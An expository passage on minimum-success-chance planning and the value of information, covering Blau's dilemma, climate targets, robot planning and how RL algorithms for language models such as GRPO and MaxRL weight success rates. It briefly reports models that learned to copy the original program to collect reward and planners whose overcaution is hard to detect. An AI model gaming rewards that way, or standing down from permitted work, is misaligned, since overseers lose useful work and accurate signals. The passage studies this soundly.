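The refusal also follows from Wakker's theorem, because a floor violates independence. The council prefers sandbags, which cost $1 million and have a 90% chance of success, to the barrier, which costs $10 million and has a 100% chance. If each plan is mixed equally with a third that costs $1 million and has an 80% chance, the preference reverses, because the mixture with sandbags has an 85% chance and falls below the floor, while the mixture with the barrier has a 90% chance and meets it. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty*, use an argument of this form to show that planning for climate targets violates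 independence.

Their paper concerns the target of keeping global warming below 2°C. No affordable policy can guarantee this, so they interpret the target as a limit on the probability of crossing 2°C. They suppose that *climate sensitivity*, which measures how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C, and that society accepts a 50% risk. A lax policy keeps warming below the target only if sensitivity is 2°C, a middling policy also works if it is 3°C, and a strict policy works in all three cases. Without more information, the middling policy is the cheapest acceptable choice, with a risk of one-third. If scientists first discover the true sensitivity, society has to adopt the cheapest policy that works for that value. If the three policies cost 1, 3 and 8 units, this raises the average cost from 3 to 4. Learning the sensitivity raises the average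 cost whenever the lax and strict policies together cost more than twice as much as the middling one.

Perfect information turns every chance of success into 0 or 1, so a 50% minimum becomes as strict as a 99% minimum and may be impossible to meet. If no policy could keep warming below 2°C when climate sensitivity is 4°C, society could meet the 50% minimum before learning the sensitivity but not after learning that it is 4°C.

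The step function cannot rank the remaining plans at that point, because they all score minus infinity. If society then chose the cheapest plan, it would make no effort to reduce emissions. Schmidt and colleagues call that outcome clearly unsatisfactory. They also show that neither problem depends on perfect information, since partial evidence can tighten the target in the same way.

### Blau's dilemma

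The argument about floors and information began in operations research. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which perfect information and a sample result both have negative value, and perfect information is worth less. The council's forecasts follow the same order, with the second forecast worth −$450,000 and the perfect one −$900,000. Blau considered the dilemma only apparent and suggested a way to resolve it.

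Charnes and Cooper, who founded the method, replied within about a year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975). They distinguished the odd ranking of the two kinds of information from their negative values. They also complained that Blau had raised philosophical objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without working them out.

Other critics objected to the method itself. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared it with *recourse* models, in which the planner pays to correct whatever goes wrong. They distinguished mathematical equivalence between models from economic equivalence, and argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost when a planner moves from recourse to a minimum success chance. They found little evidence that people who used such constraints took the necessary care, and judged the method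 "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Two models can lead to the same actions but give different values for information. Suppose another council has no floor but counts a flood as a loss of $50 million. Like the first council, it buys sandbags without a forecast and rents the barrier only when a perfect forecast warns of a severe season. But it values that forecast at +$4.1 million, while the first council values it at −$0.9 million.

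In their *Response*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) argued that their critics had condemned all chance-constrained planning based on one artificial example, and that the analysis of this example was wrong. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) thought this objection tangential and stood by their conclusions.

Irving LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compares the best results a planner can achieve under different assumptions about what the planner will learn. Schmidt and colleagues regard this as the rigorous confirmation of Blau's problem.

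Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, offered a Bayesian treatment that trades cost against the probability of missing the target and does not penalize information. LaValle's 1987 *Response* objected that this problem is not equivalent to the original one, so the absence of a penalty does not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's own *Response* gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function in such a treatment must be linear. Robert Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, also from 1987, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

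LaValle's objection seems right. The council that counts a flood as a $50 million loss has no dilemma, but it also sets no minimum chance of success, so its sensible treatment of forecasts does not make the first council's refusal any more reasonable. An error in one published example would not save the method either, since the flood example needs only two states and two plans.

### A floor on the whole policy

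The council can keep its floor and lose its aversion to forecasts if it applies the step function once, to its overall chance of success. Let q_m be the probability of forecast m, and p_m the chance of success after it. The rule so far has been

p_m ≥ α for every m,

and the new rule is

Σ_m q_m p_m ≥ α.

Any plan that was acceptable without a forecast is still acceptable with one, because the council can carry it out whatever the forecaster reports. So information can never raise the cost of the best plan.

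The drawback of this repair is the policy it leads the council to choose. The council buys sandbags if the season will be mild and does nothing if it will be severe. Doing nothing is the cheapest choice in a severe season, and the constraint allows it because the town will still stay dry 90% of the time overall. The expected cost falls to $0.9 million, so the forecast is now worth $100,000. The council saves that money by leaving the town undefended when it knows that a severe flood is coming.

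The town floods no more often than it would have with sandbags and no forecast. But the council rejects a barrier that would certainly work, on the grounds that the season might have been mild. Schmidt and colleagues find the same flaw in climate policy. Under a 50% limit on the whole policy, society could learn that climate sensitivity is 4°C and respond by not reducing emissions at all. They call this recommendation questionable because its only basis is that the target would have been met if scientists had found something else.

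Machina's agents reason this way about all their choices, but the fact that the season could have been mild doesn't help people whose town has flooded.

The council would also need to stick to its original policy. If it made a new plan after the warning and required a 90% chance of success from that point on, it would rent the barrier. Climate regulators may instead become less strict over time. According to *Moving targets*, when the dangerous threshold is uncertain, future regulators will tend to relax today's plans even if nobody learns anything new.

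Schmidt and colleagues prefer to drop the minimum success chance. Their *cost-risk analysis* minimizes w × cost + risk, where w is the number of percentage points of risk that society would accept to save one unit of cost. This objective is linear in the probability of success, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and free information never has negative value.

Somebody then has to choose w, a judgement that a political target lets people avoid. Decision-makers find it hard to put a price on a probability, as the paper acknowledges. A low price also leaves the town undefended again. A council that counted a flood as a loss of $8 million would not rent a $10 million barrier even if it knew a severe season was coming. But here the council refuses because of how much it cares about flooding, not because of what might have happened in a mild season.

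Economists are still working on the compromise. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports a framework by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that considers quantified economic damages and a precautionary temperature target separately.

A plain floor on the chance of success remains reasonable if the planner will learn little before it has to act. Schmidt and colleagues would also accept one when nobody needs to know the value of information and the planner can adapt so easily that it gains nothing by preparing for new information.

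### The same choice in robotics

A robot that takes measurements as it moves keeps getting new information, so its designers have to decide at which points the minimum success chance applies. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks. Rocks do 10 units of damage, and the expected damage must not exceed 5, which is equivalent to requiring at least a 50% chance of an undamaged drive.

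The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8 if the sensor detects rocks there and falls to 2 after a favourable reading. When the limit applies only to the plan as a whole, the best plan is to enter tunnel A even after a bad reading, because the average expected damage across both readings is still 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They add that a rover that recalculates its plan after the bad reading will turn to tunnel B, and that in a simplified version of the problem such a rover would have done better to choose B from the start.

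Their remedy is to apply the limit at every later point, including any damage the rover expects it has already suffered. The best plan then stays best as the rover carries it out, and it never needs random choices. But the rover again avoids information. Without a sensor, it could use tunnel A on every trip, whereas with one it would have to use tunnel B on half of them. The sensor cuts the chance of hitting rocks from 50% to 10%, but the rover's objective reflects only the lost reward.

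*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) also places its constraint on the robot's beliefs after each observation. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead require the total cost of the whole journey to stay within a budget with a given probability, as judged from the start. A planner normally can't work backwards one step at a time under such a constraint, because the right action depends on what has already happened. Lu and Yi solve this by treating the remaining budget as part of the robot's current situation. The robot can then stick to a plan made at the start, but once it has exceeded the budget, the constraint gives it no further reason to be careful on that journey.

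An average can stay within a limit even when individual cases differ widely. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a robot had to limit how often it made contact with something in a busy picking zone. As the limit tightened from 30% to 2%, the average contact rate stayed within it and the route cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate limits, some individual runs exceeded the limit. The robot's route cost was also lower than that of the best single fixed route policy, 25.49 against 29.35, because no fixed policy had a contact rate close to the limit and the robot could vary its behaviour around it.

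*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions of the limit. In its example, a planner faces two equally likely situations and may break a safety limit at most 5% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never breaks the limit in situation A, but breaks it 10% of the time in situation B. Standing down earns 0.3 and is always safe. If the 5% applies on average, the planner uses the cautious plan in both situations and earns 0.8. If it applies in each situation, the planner must stand down in B and earns 0.55 on average. Under this stricter rule, a planner that could not tell the situations apart could still use the cautious plan in both, so being able to distinguish them lowers the planner's average earnings by 0.25.

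Bagci and colleagues accept that loss to get protection in every situation. They tested several learning methods on five simulated air-strike scenarios. One method that constrained the average could meet its limit overall while violating it in a single scenario at almost four times the allowed rate. Their own method, which restricts the planner to actions that a risk model has approved for the current scenario, kept its estimated violation rate within 5% in all five. Because the planner could also stand down, it always had a way to meet the floor.

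That option makes excessive caution hard to detect. To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the limit no more than 5% of the time, a planner needs at least 59 trials without a violation. A planner that avoids anything risky may never run those trials, and will then stand down in situation A as well, earning only 0.3. Its perfect safety record does not show that an acceptable plan was available.

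## Training AI systems on transformed success rates

A planner who sets a floor knows the objective, but people who train language models often apply a function to the chance of success without choosing it. The function follows from how their training algorithm weights each answer.

The training method is *reinforcement learning* with right-or-wrong rewards. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Each round has four steps:

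1. Pick a *prompt*, the text that sets the problem.
2. Have the model write several answers, say 16. They differ because the model picks its words at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters.
3. Run a checker that marks each answer right or wrong.
4. Adjust the parameters so that answers like the right ones become more probable.

The model's success rate on a prompt, p, is the total probability that it gives to right answers.

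### How the weights determine the function

In the fourth step, the algorithm gives each answer yᵢ a weight Zᵢ and moves the parameters by a small multiple of

(1/M) Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇ln π(yᵢ),

where M is the number of answers, π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to answer yᵢ, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. In REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, right answers have a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0.

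REINFORCE's average step is the sum, over all the right answers y, of ∇ln π(y) times π(y), the probability that the model writes y. Since ∇ln π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), π(y) cancels, leaving the sum of ∇π(y), which is ∇p. On average, REINFORCE therefore moves the model in the direction that raises p fastest. If an algorithm's weights multiply this average step by a factor that depends on p, the algorithm maximizes a different function, h(p), whose slope is that factor.

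Davis and Recht used this argument to find h for several popular algorithms. *Rejection sampling* discards the wrong answers and averages over the K right ones, which gives each right answer a weight of M/K. Since K/M estimates p, this weight is roughly 1/p, the slope of ln p. *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which was used in training DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the average step, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks is √(p(1 − p)), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), would give the slope of the log-odds.

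Each algorithm maximizes the average of its h(p) across the prompts in the training set. Its h(p) closely matches the logarithm, the arcsine function or the log-odds when there are many answers per prompt. The table shows the weights for groups of 16 answers, listing the weight on each right answer first.

| Rule for the weight | Function h | 2 of 16 right | 14 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark minus the group's mean | p | +0.88, −0.13 | +0.13, −0.88 |
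| The same, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | Nearly 2 arcsin √p | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| The same, divided by the mean | Nearly ln p | +7.00, −1.00 | +0.14, −1.00 |
| The same, divided by the variance | Nearly the log-odds | +8.00, −1.14 | +1.14, −8.00 |

Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO reinforces right answers more than it penalizes wrong ones when success is rare, and does the opposite when success is common. The GRPO row shows this pattern.

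*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than twenty methods. Nine of them still maximize p or a fixed multiple of it, so their unusual weights change how training proceeds but not its goal.

### A penalty for changing the model

If a model trains on a single prompt, answering correctly every time is best under any increasing h. Many developers, however, subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a number β times the relative entropy between the new model's answers and the old one's. The best success rate then balances gains in h against this penalty, so it depends on the choice of h.

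If the model can adjust its answers to one prompt freely, setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of p₀ + h′(p)/β,

where p₀ is the starting model's success rate and h′ is the slope of h. Take β = 0.5 and a hard prompt with a starting rate of 1%. The best rate is 6.9% if h is p itself and 45% if h is ln p. For a prompt that starts at 50%, the two objectives nearly agree, at 88% and 90%. The logarithm thus justifies a much larger departure from the starting model on hard prompts. For GRPO with such a penalty, Mroueh proves that repeated rounds settle at a success rate above the starting model's.

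Some engineers subtract the penalty from each answer's mark before the algorithm standardizes the marks. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this is safe only when h is a straight line. Under GRPO, it changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the objective. They instead apply the penalty after standardizing, and count against each word both its own penalty and the later penalties it leads to.

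### The logarithm as a mixture of repeated attempts

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers should maximize ln p on purpose. They start from the expansion

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts *pass@k*. Raising ln p therefore means raising the sum pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + ⋯, while an algorithm that maximizes p uses only the first term, pass@1.

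The MaxRL method averages over only the right answers and skips a prompt that has none. Its practical form also subtracts the group's mean, which gives the third row of the table. A programmer can convert GRPO to MaxRL by changing one line of code to divide by the mean mark instead of the standard deviation.

The number of answers per prompt, N, changes what MaxRL maximizes. When at least one answer is right, the average step is ∇ln p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average step over all groups is

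[(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p] ∇p.

This is exactly the step for the first N terms of the expansion. Subtracting the mean, while still skipping groups with no right answer, reduces this to N − 1 terms. With one answer per prompt, the factor in brackets is 1 and MaxRL is identical to REINFORCE. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1%, the factor is 15.9 with 16 answers and 632 with 1,000 answers, compared with 1,000 for the true logarithm. Under REINFORCE, extra answers only make the estimate of the step less noisy.

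Stopping after N terms also removes the logarithm's infinite penalty for a success rate of zero. With 16 terms, that rate scores −3.38. Suppose one system has success rates of 99% and 0% on two problems, and another has a rate of 1% on both. The full logarithm ranks the second system higher, but the 16-term version ranks the first higher, with total scores of −3.39 and −6.45.

### What the experiments found

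Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where ordinary supervised training maximizes the logarithm of the success rate exactly. They trained a ResNet-50 network to label ImageNet photographs, telling it only whether each guess was right. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting success rate, even with many guesses per image. MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of guesses grew. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related method, with GRPO between the two extremes.

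In the second experiment, a small model with about 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes drawn from a set of one million. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the average of the others and still maximizes p. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

The third experiment trained a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and was still improving at the end. RLOO and GRPO also lost much of their pass@k, while MaxRL's stayed above the untrained model's for much of the run.

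The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the models trained with MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the GRPO models and the untrained model. The GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k. The paper's claim of an up to 20-fold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison and assumes a perfect checker that can pick out a right answer among many wrong ones.

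MaxRL requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1. The paper's method, TailRL, treats every reward level t as a separate test, which an answer passes if its reward exceeds t. It maximizes the average of ln P(reward > t) over all levels. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, this average is ln p and the method is MaxRL.

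For each reward level, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that pass. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three answers pass every level below 0.5, so they split the credit from that half of the range and earn about 0.17 each. Only the best answer passes the levels above 0.5, so it earns another 0.5, for a total of about 0.67. The best answer gets four times the credit of each answer with a reward of 0.5, although its reward is only twice as high.

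They compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO on four tasks:

- In locating objects in photographs, TailRL with 16 guesses per image beat both baselines with 1,024.
- In mazes, the starting models found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time. Near the bottom of this range only TailRL learned reliably, and near the top the methods performed similarly.
- In clicking on the right part of a computer screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on one attempt. But TailRL needed only 8 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter model, to match RLOO's success in 1,024.
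- In speeding up computer programs, a correct program's reward was its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. TailRL produced more broken programs, but its average reward was 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

### Whether the logarithm is a better goal

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself. They also doubt that maximum likelihood, the principle that justifies the logarithm in supervised learning, applies when a question has several right answers. Tajwar and colleagues reply in effect that the event to predict is "the answer is correct", whichever right answer the model gives. On that reading, the likelihood is the chance that the model gets every training problem right with one attempt at each, which is the product of its chances on the individual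 problems. That product suits a goal with many necessary parts, but a model doesn't need to solve 50,000 practice problems in a single run.

Repeated sampling is a better reason to train on a transformed success rate. A programmer who can test 16 candidate programs and keep one that works cares about pass@16, the chance that at least one of them works. Suppose instead that the number of attempts is uncertain, and the chance of making k attempts is proportional to 1/k up to a limit of 16, so that the programmer makes one attempt 30% of the time and sixteen attempts 2% of the time. The 16-term objective is then the programmer's overall chance of success, up to scale and an added constant, which makes it ordinary expected utility. In MaxRL, however, the developer's computing budget sets the limit, rather than anything about the model's users. The argument is also weaker where no reliable checker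 exists, because extra attempts then help much less.

Much of the experimental evidence supports a different claim, that training on the logarithm is a good way to reach a high p. In the program-speed task, TailRL earned nearly three times the average reward of the methods that try to maximize average reward, so someone who cared only about average reward would still choose the TailRL model. This is partly because right answers to hard prompts are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, so the few groups that do need a large weight for the model to learn from them.

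The MaxRL and TailRL papers share several authors, so the Meta study by Decugis and colleagues is a useful outside test. They trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b). A larger b means extra attempts help more.

| Training | b | Unsolved share left after ten times as many attempts |
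|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.39 | 41% |
| Maximizing p | 0.34 | 46% |
| MaxRL | 0.37 | 43% |
| Maximizing success in two attempts | 0.39 | 41% |

Maximizing p raised overall success rates the most, but it helped easy problems more than hard ones. MaxRL reduced that imbalance, and so did pass@2, a much milder function than the logarithm. On a set of programming-contest problems, the methods with the best pass@100 put the most emphasis on prompts with success rates between 25% and 40%. MaxRL puts the most emphasis on prompts with success rates near zero, where few correct answers are available and the signal is noisy. Decugis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with hard prompts and shifting towards easier ones as the model improves.

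They also measured each prompt's progress in log-odds. If every prompt gains the same amount in log-odds, b stays roughly the same, because for small p an equal gain multiplies every success rate by the same factor. This use of log-odds describes the effect of training and doesn't require log-odds to be the training objective.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He studies functions with slope p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives p and γ = 1 gives ln p. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is right. The step is then the average direction of the right answers multiplied by 1/16 with γ = 0, by 1 with γ = 1 and by 8.5 with γ = 2. A high γ therefore makes a large change to the model because of one lucky answer. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on how noisy these steps are, how success will be measured and how easily each prompt's success rate changes, so there is no general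 reason to prefer the logarithm.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat et al., 2026) shows that training for pass@k, which emphasizes hard prompts, can lower pass@1. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps on hard prompts may hurt on others. A developer then faces the same choice as the research team that could solve more problems by neglecting the harder one.

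Other results on GRPO are mixed. *ReCo* (2026) found that a GRPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B had a lower pass@64 than the untrained model on all five benchmarks, and that different weights recovered 11.3 points on average. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, among models that act over several turns, those trained with GRPO or one of two other algorithms consistently outperformed their untrained versions as the number of attempts grew.

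In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO beat a carefully tuned form of rejection sampling on the same prompts by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, even though rejection sampling is closer to the logarithm. This is weak evidence against the logarithm, because the two methods also treat wrong answers differently. Rejection sampling discards them, and Decugis and colleagues found that reinforcing right answers alone makes a model's output collapse onto a few patterns. MaxRL, which also uses wrong answers, avoids this weakness.

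A developer who cares about single attempts can therefore choose between ln p and p based on which one trains the model better. That seems to depend on how many of the prompts are hard.

### Prompts as the point where uncertainty resolves

In these training methods, the division into prompts determines which uncertainty counts as already resolved. The success rate p includes the chance within a prompt, such as the model's random choice of words. The algorithm then applies h to each prompt's p and averages the results over prompts.

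Suppose developers train a household robot in a simulator to fetch a cup. Half the time the cup is in the kitchen, where the robot succeeds in 50% of attempts, and half the time it is in the attic, where the robot succeeds in 2%. If the prompt is just "fetch the cup", the success rate p is 26%, and ln p is −1.35. If the prompt names the room, there are two prompts, and the average of ln p is −2.30, the logarithm of 10%. Naming the room lowers the score even if the robot behaves the same way.

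The split also changes what the robot learns. With one prompt, an extra percentage point of success counts equally in both rooms. With two prompts, a point in the attic counts 25 times as much as a point in the kitchen under ln p, 13 times as much under log-odds and 3.6 times as much under GRPO's arcsine function. If h is p, the two points count equally with one prompt or two. Developers who add detail to their prompts may therefore change the objective without meaning to.

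*CurveRL* (2026) proposes weights that depend on how a prompt's success rate ranks among all prompts, instead of on the rate alone. Splitting one prompt could then also change the weights on others.

### Why this training need not teach a model to avoid information

The doctor who averaged ln p refused the free test for three strains, but a model trained to maximize ln p would learn to order it. Suppose the prompt describes the patient, the model can order the test before it prescribes a drug, and the checker marks only whether the patient recovers. Ordering the test raises the success rate for that prompt from 5% to 8%, which also raises ln p and any other increasing h. The training algorithm applies h to this overall success rate, never to the chance of recovery after the test result.

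The argument is less obvious when training also penalizes departures from the starting model. Yao and colleagues analyse such an objective, a curved function of the success rate minus an expected penalty. The space-probe director had a reason to avoid free data because the director's objective had the same form. Training differs because it adjusts the model's whole way of responding to a prompt at once. In Yao and colleagues' formula, the factor h′(p) is the same for every word of an answer, whatever the model has found out along the way. The trained model therefore resembles a resolute agent, which loses nothing by gathering information. Gathering information might still incur a penalty if the starting model seldom did it.

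This argument is theoretical, and its experimental support is indirect. In the Meta study's software-engineering runs, the success rate on bugs that the model had not trained on rose from 44% to 77%. A model that avoided reading unfamiliar code would be unlikely to improve so much. But the study did not test whether a model would decline useful information.

Information aversion could still enter in other ways. For example, developers might use the training objective to decide what to put in the prompts. If they added the laboratory result to each prompt, the model would cure 8% of patients instead of 5%, but the average of ln p would fall from −3.00 to −3.25. Developers who chose the prompt format with the higher average would therefore leave the result out.

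Rewarding a model for its own estimate of success would also be risky. Decugis and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to set the weights at intermediate steps of a long task. This should be harmless, because the algorithm would still compare actions at each step by how often they lead to success. But if the model were rewarded after each observation with the logarithm of its estimated chance of success, it would have the same incentives as the doctor who refused the test.

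### Planning by the log-probability of desired observations

Active inference also uses logarithms of probabilities, but in a different place. It describes an agent's goal as a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to make. One way to score a plan is to average the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to what the agent will observe.

Suppose the desired distribution gives recovery a probability of 99% and death 1%. Recovery then scores ln 0.99, or −0.01, and death scores ln 0.01, or −4.61. A plan with success chance p has an average score of −4.61 + 4.60p, which is linear in p. The agent orders the test for three strains because the test raises its average score from −4.38 to −4.24, and it is indifferent to a test that would not change the treatment. The logarithm only sets the utilities of the two outcomes, so the agent maximizes expected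 utility.

In the standard theory, agents minimize the *expected free energy*, which is the negative of this score minus the expected information gain. Subtracting the information gain rewards the agent for learning. For the patient with a 10% chance of recovery, the blood test that is right 80% of the time yields 0.073 units of information about the outcome, and a percentage point of recovery chance is worth 0.046 units. The agent would therefore accept a drop in the chance of recovery from 10% to 8.4% in order to run the test, even though the test helps nobody.

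The extended quantity that Millidge and colleagues consider more natural, which they call the *free energy of the future*, penalizes learning instead. They conclude that the bonus for learning is built in and does not follow from the theory's basic principle.

Whether the penalty makes an agent avoid information depends on how the designer defines the goal. If the goal specifies desirable observations separately for each hidden state of the world, the penalty discourages the agent from learning about those states. If the goal concerns only the observations, as in the medical example, the other term in the free energy of the future contains an equal bonus that cancels the penalty, leaving the agent with the straight-line score.

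Millidge and colleagues propose a third objective, which is to minimize the relative entropy between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This keeps the bonus for learning and gives it a clearer justification. But it rewards matching the desired distribution rather than making success as likely as possible. If the desired chance of recovery is 90%, a plan that cures 90% of patients has a relative entropy of 0, while a plan that cures everyone has a relative entropy of 0.105, so the agent would choose the plan that cures fewer patients.

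## Deciding when log-odds or log-probability is a sound working measure

A developer who cares only about p may still train a model on ln p because the training works better. Similarly, people who face very poor odds sometimes use log-odds as a working measure to guide daily choices without changing their goal. They have defended it as a unit of progress, a betting rule, a search aid and a support for morale, and each defence depends on different conditions.

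### A unit for adding up work

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post described a model in which log-odds are the natural unit of progress. A research effort succeeds if its quality exceeds some threshold t. Let x be the quality that the researchers can expect to reach and ε the part that depends on luck, so that they succeed if x + ε > t. If luck follows a *logistic distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

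p = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − t)/s)),

where s measures how much luck varies. The odds, p/(1 − p), are then e^((x − t)/s), and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of p = (x − t)/s.

Each unit of quality adds 1/s to the log-odds, wherever the threshold t lies. Two people who disagree about t, and therefore about p, can still agree on how much a project adds to the log-odds.

In the commenter's example, one person puts the risk of disaster at 20% and another puts it at 99%. A brilliant result might lower the first figure to 10% and the second to 98%. The chance of avoiding disaster rises by ten percentage points for the first person and one for the second, but in log-odds the gains are 1.17 and 1.01 bits. Someone else in the thread compared the two to plane crash survivors swimming towards a shore. The optimist thinks the shore is a few miles away and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand, but they agree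 on how far they have swum.

Log-odds are also useful for dividing credit evenly among projects that multiply the odds by the same factor. If ten projects each double the odds of success, starting from a 0.1% chance, they raise the chance to 50.6%, and each adds one bit of log-odds. In percentage points, the first project to finish adds 0.1 and the last adds 16.7, even if the order was accidental.

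The agreement depends on how luck is distributed. If luck is normally distributed, raising quality by one standard deviation adds 2.8 to the log-odds estimated by someone who thinks the effort is three standard deviations short of the threshold, but only 1.7 to the log-odds estimated by someone who thinks it is one short. The two people must also agree on s and on how much quality a month of work adds.

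Log-probability is the right measure when success instead requires several independent steps, as it did for the research team that needed both halves of a proof. The chance of success p is then the product of the steps' chances, so ln p is the sum of their logarithms, and doubling the chance of any one step adds ln 2 (1 bit) whatever the other chances are. Another commenter imagined picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a single guess ten times as likely to open the lock, which adds 3.32 bits to the log-probability whether there are three dials or ten. The log-odds rise by almost the same amount while p is small. Learning the last unknown digit, however, raises p from 10% to 100%, which still adds 3.32 bits to the log-probability but makes the log-odds infinite.

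Log-probability is a unit for comparing work on the same chain of necessary steps. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish says it is legitimate to pick one necessary part of a plan and start on it, even if the other parts are unlikely to come together. Suppose that part has a 20% chance of success and the work would double it. If three other steps have a 10% chance each, the work adds 0.02 percentage points to the plan's chance of success. If they have a 50% chance each, it adds 2.5 percentage points. Both projects gain ln 2 in log-probability, so somebody choosing between the two plans also needs to know p, each plan's chance of success.

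Neither derivation shows that equal gains are equally valuable. One commenter remarked that people can measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar the same. Consistent with this, Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance seemed closer to 50%, where the logistic curve is steep, and that such times matter more. An agent that valued every bit equally would not have this reason to save its effort for those times.

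### Betting fractions of a bankroll

Yudkowsky gave a different justification in the thread, when he replied to the commenter who had called the objective incoherent. He compared playing for log-odds to betting a fraction of one's bankroll, as the *Kelly criterion* recommends. This rule tells a gambler to stake the fraction f that maximizes the expected logarithm of the bankroll. For an even-money bet that wins with probability w, the gambler maximizes

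w ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) ln(1 − f),

and the best f is 2w − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, that means staking half of everything. Many people find this reckless, but *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) points out that the rule is cautious, since it maximizes the expected logarithm of the bankroll and not its expected size. A gambler with $1,000 who follows it would risk no more than $750 for an equal chance of winning $3,000, although that bet gains $1,125 on average.

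The logarithm is used because each bet multiplies the bankroll by some factor. The logarithm of the bankroll is therefore a sum with one term for each bet, and over a long run the average term determines how fast the bankroll grows. A gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest average bankroll but almost certainly goes broke.

Yudkowsky argued that an agent with a low chance of success should play for log-odds in the short run if it expects more opportunities of the same kind and does not expect a chance to gain a lot of probability at once. The horizon must also be long enough to reach diminishing returns, if the agent gets that far. His example is a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. Somebody who expects more bets, and for whom extra money eventually becomes less valuable, should decline it. He added that over the long run, the agent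 should play for the probability itself.

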